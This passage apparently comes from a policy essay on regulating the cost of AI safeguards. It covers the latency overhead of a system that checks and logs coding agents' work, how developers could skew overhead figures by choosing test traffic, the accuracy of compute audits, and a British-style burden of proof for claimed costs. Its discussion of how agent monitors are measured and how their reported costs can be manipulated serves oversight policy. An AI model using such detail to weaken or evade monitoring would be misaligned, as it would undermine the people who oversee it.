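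A safeguard's measured overhead also depends on the traffic used in the test. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) describes a system that checks and logs the work of coding agents and adds 33.3 milliseconds to each task. That is 1.1% of a call to a model that takes three seconds, but 11% of one that takes 0.3 seconds. A developer that wanted a high figure could test its safeguard on very short answers. The paper's measurement also leaves out the computing used by the AI models that do some of the checking, so it could understate the computing a safeguard needs. A company might prefer a low figure in its advertising and a high one in a request for an exemption, so the regulator should compare the two.

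Checking a whole company's computing is harder than testing one filter. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors have to confirm both how the company uses the chips they can see and that it has no others. Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total computing, the audit would be accurate enough to enforce a 25% share, but it couldn't distinguish a filter with 1% overhead from one with 3%.

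It would help to adopt the British approach to evidence, in which the employer has to prove that a precaution costs too much. This is sensible because the employer has the records. The Health and Safety Executive also expects the employer to vary its assumptions and show whether its conclusion still holds. A developer that claimed an overhead of 27% would have to show how that figure changes if its probe escalates 6% of traffic instead of 30%.
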